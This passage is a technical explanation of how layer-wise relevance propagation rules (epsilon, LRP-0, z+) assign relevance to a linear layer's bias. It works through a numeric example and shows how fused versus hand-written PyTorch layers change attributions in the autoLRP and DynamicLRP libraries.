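|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes its signed share | −8 | 2 | −6 | 8 |
| Ignored | 2.67 | −0.67 | 2 | – |
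| Separate addition, split by absolute size | 1.14 | −0.29 | 0.86 | 1.14 |

The first treatment divides by the full output, 2, as LXT's epsilon rule does. The second divides by −6, the weighted sum without the bias. The third splits the relevance at the addition in proportion to the absolute values of the weighted sum, 6, and the bias, 8, so the weighted sum receives 6/14 of the total relevance of 2, or 0.86. The matrix multiplication then divides this amount between the inputs. Otsuki and colleagues used the same kind of split at skip connections.

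Only the first treatment gives the inputs the right signs. The other two give x₁ a positive score, although it counts against the output. Ignoring the bias still makes the inputs' scores sum to the output, so that treatment would pass a simple conservation check. For the two treatments that give the bias a share, the check has to include that share.

The wrong signs in the third row come from the absolute values, which hide that the weighted sum lowers the output. Splitting the layer does not cause them. If the separate addition used LRP-0, it would assign −6 to the weighted sum and 8 to the bias, and the inputs would again receive −8 and 2.

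With the z+ rule, the split itself changes the result. A single component that includes the bias has two positive contributions, 2 from x₂ and 8 from the bias, so x₂ receives 0.4. If adding the bias is a separate component, the weighted sum of −6 is not positive, so the bias receives all the relevance and x₂ receives none.

Which case applies can depend on how a programmer wrote the layer. In ordinary use, PyTorch's built-in linear layer records the multiplication and the addition as one fused node, `AddmmBackward`, when it processes a batch of vectors. The same calculation written out by hand leaves two nodes:

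```python
fused = torch.nn.functional.linear(x, W, b)
split = x @ W.T + b
```

autoLRP treats the fused node as a single unit with one rule. Its configuration table has an entry for `AddmmBackward`, which a user can set to z+, for example. That entry does not apply to the second line of code, whose nodes have different names. The library raises an error if a node has no matching entry at all, but not if it matches an entry that the user forgot to change.

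DynamicLRP's published list of operations includes matrix multiplication, convolution and addition, but not the fused node. The code must still handle it, because VGG16 ends in three built-in linear layers with biases, and Lee and Millan Arias report rules for all 90 of its nodes. The list does not specify which share the bias receives. A user can find out by running both lines with the weights (−4, 2), a bias of 8 and the input (2, 1), using the epsilon rule with a very small ε. Comparing the two attributions with the table shows how each line treats the bias. If the attributions differ, they depend on how the programmer wrote the layer.
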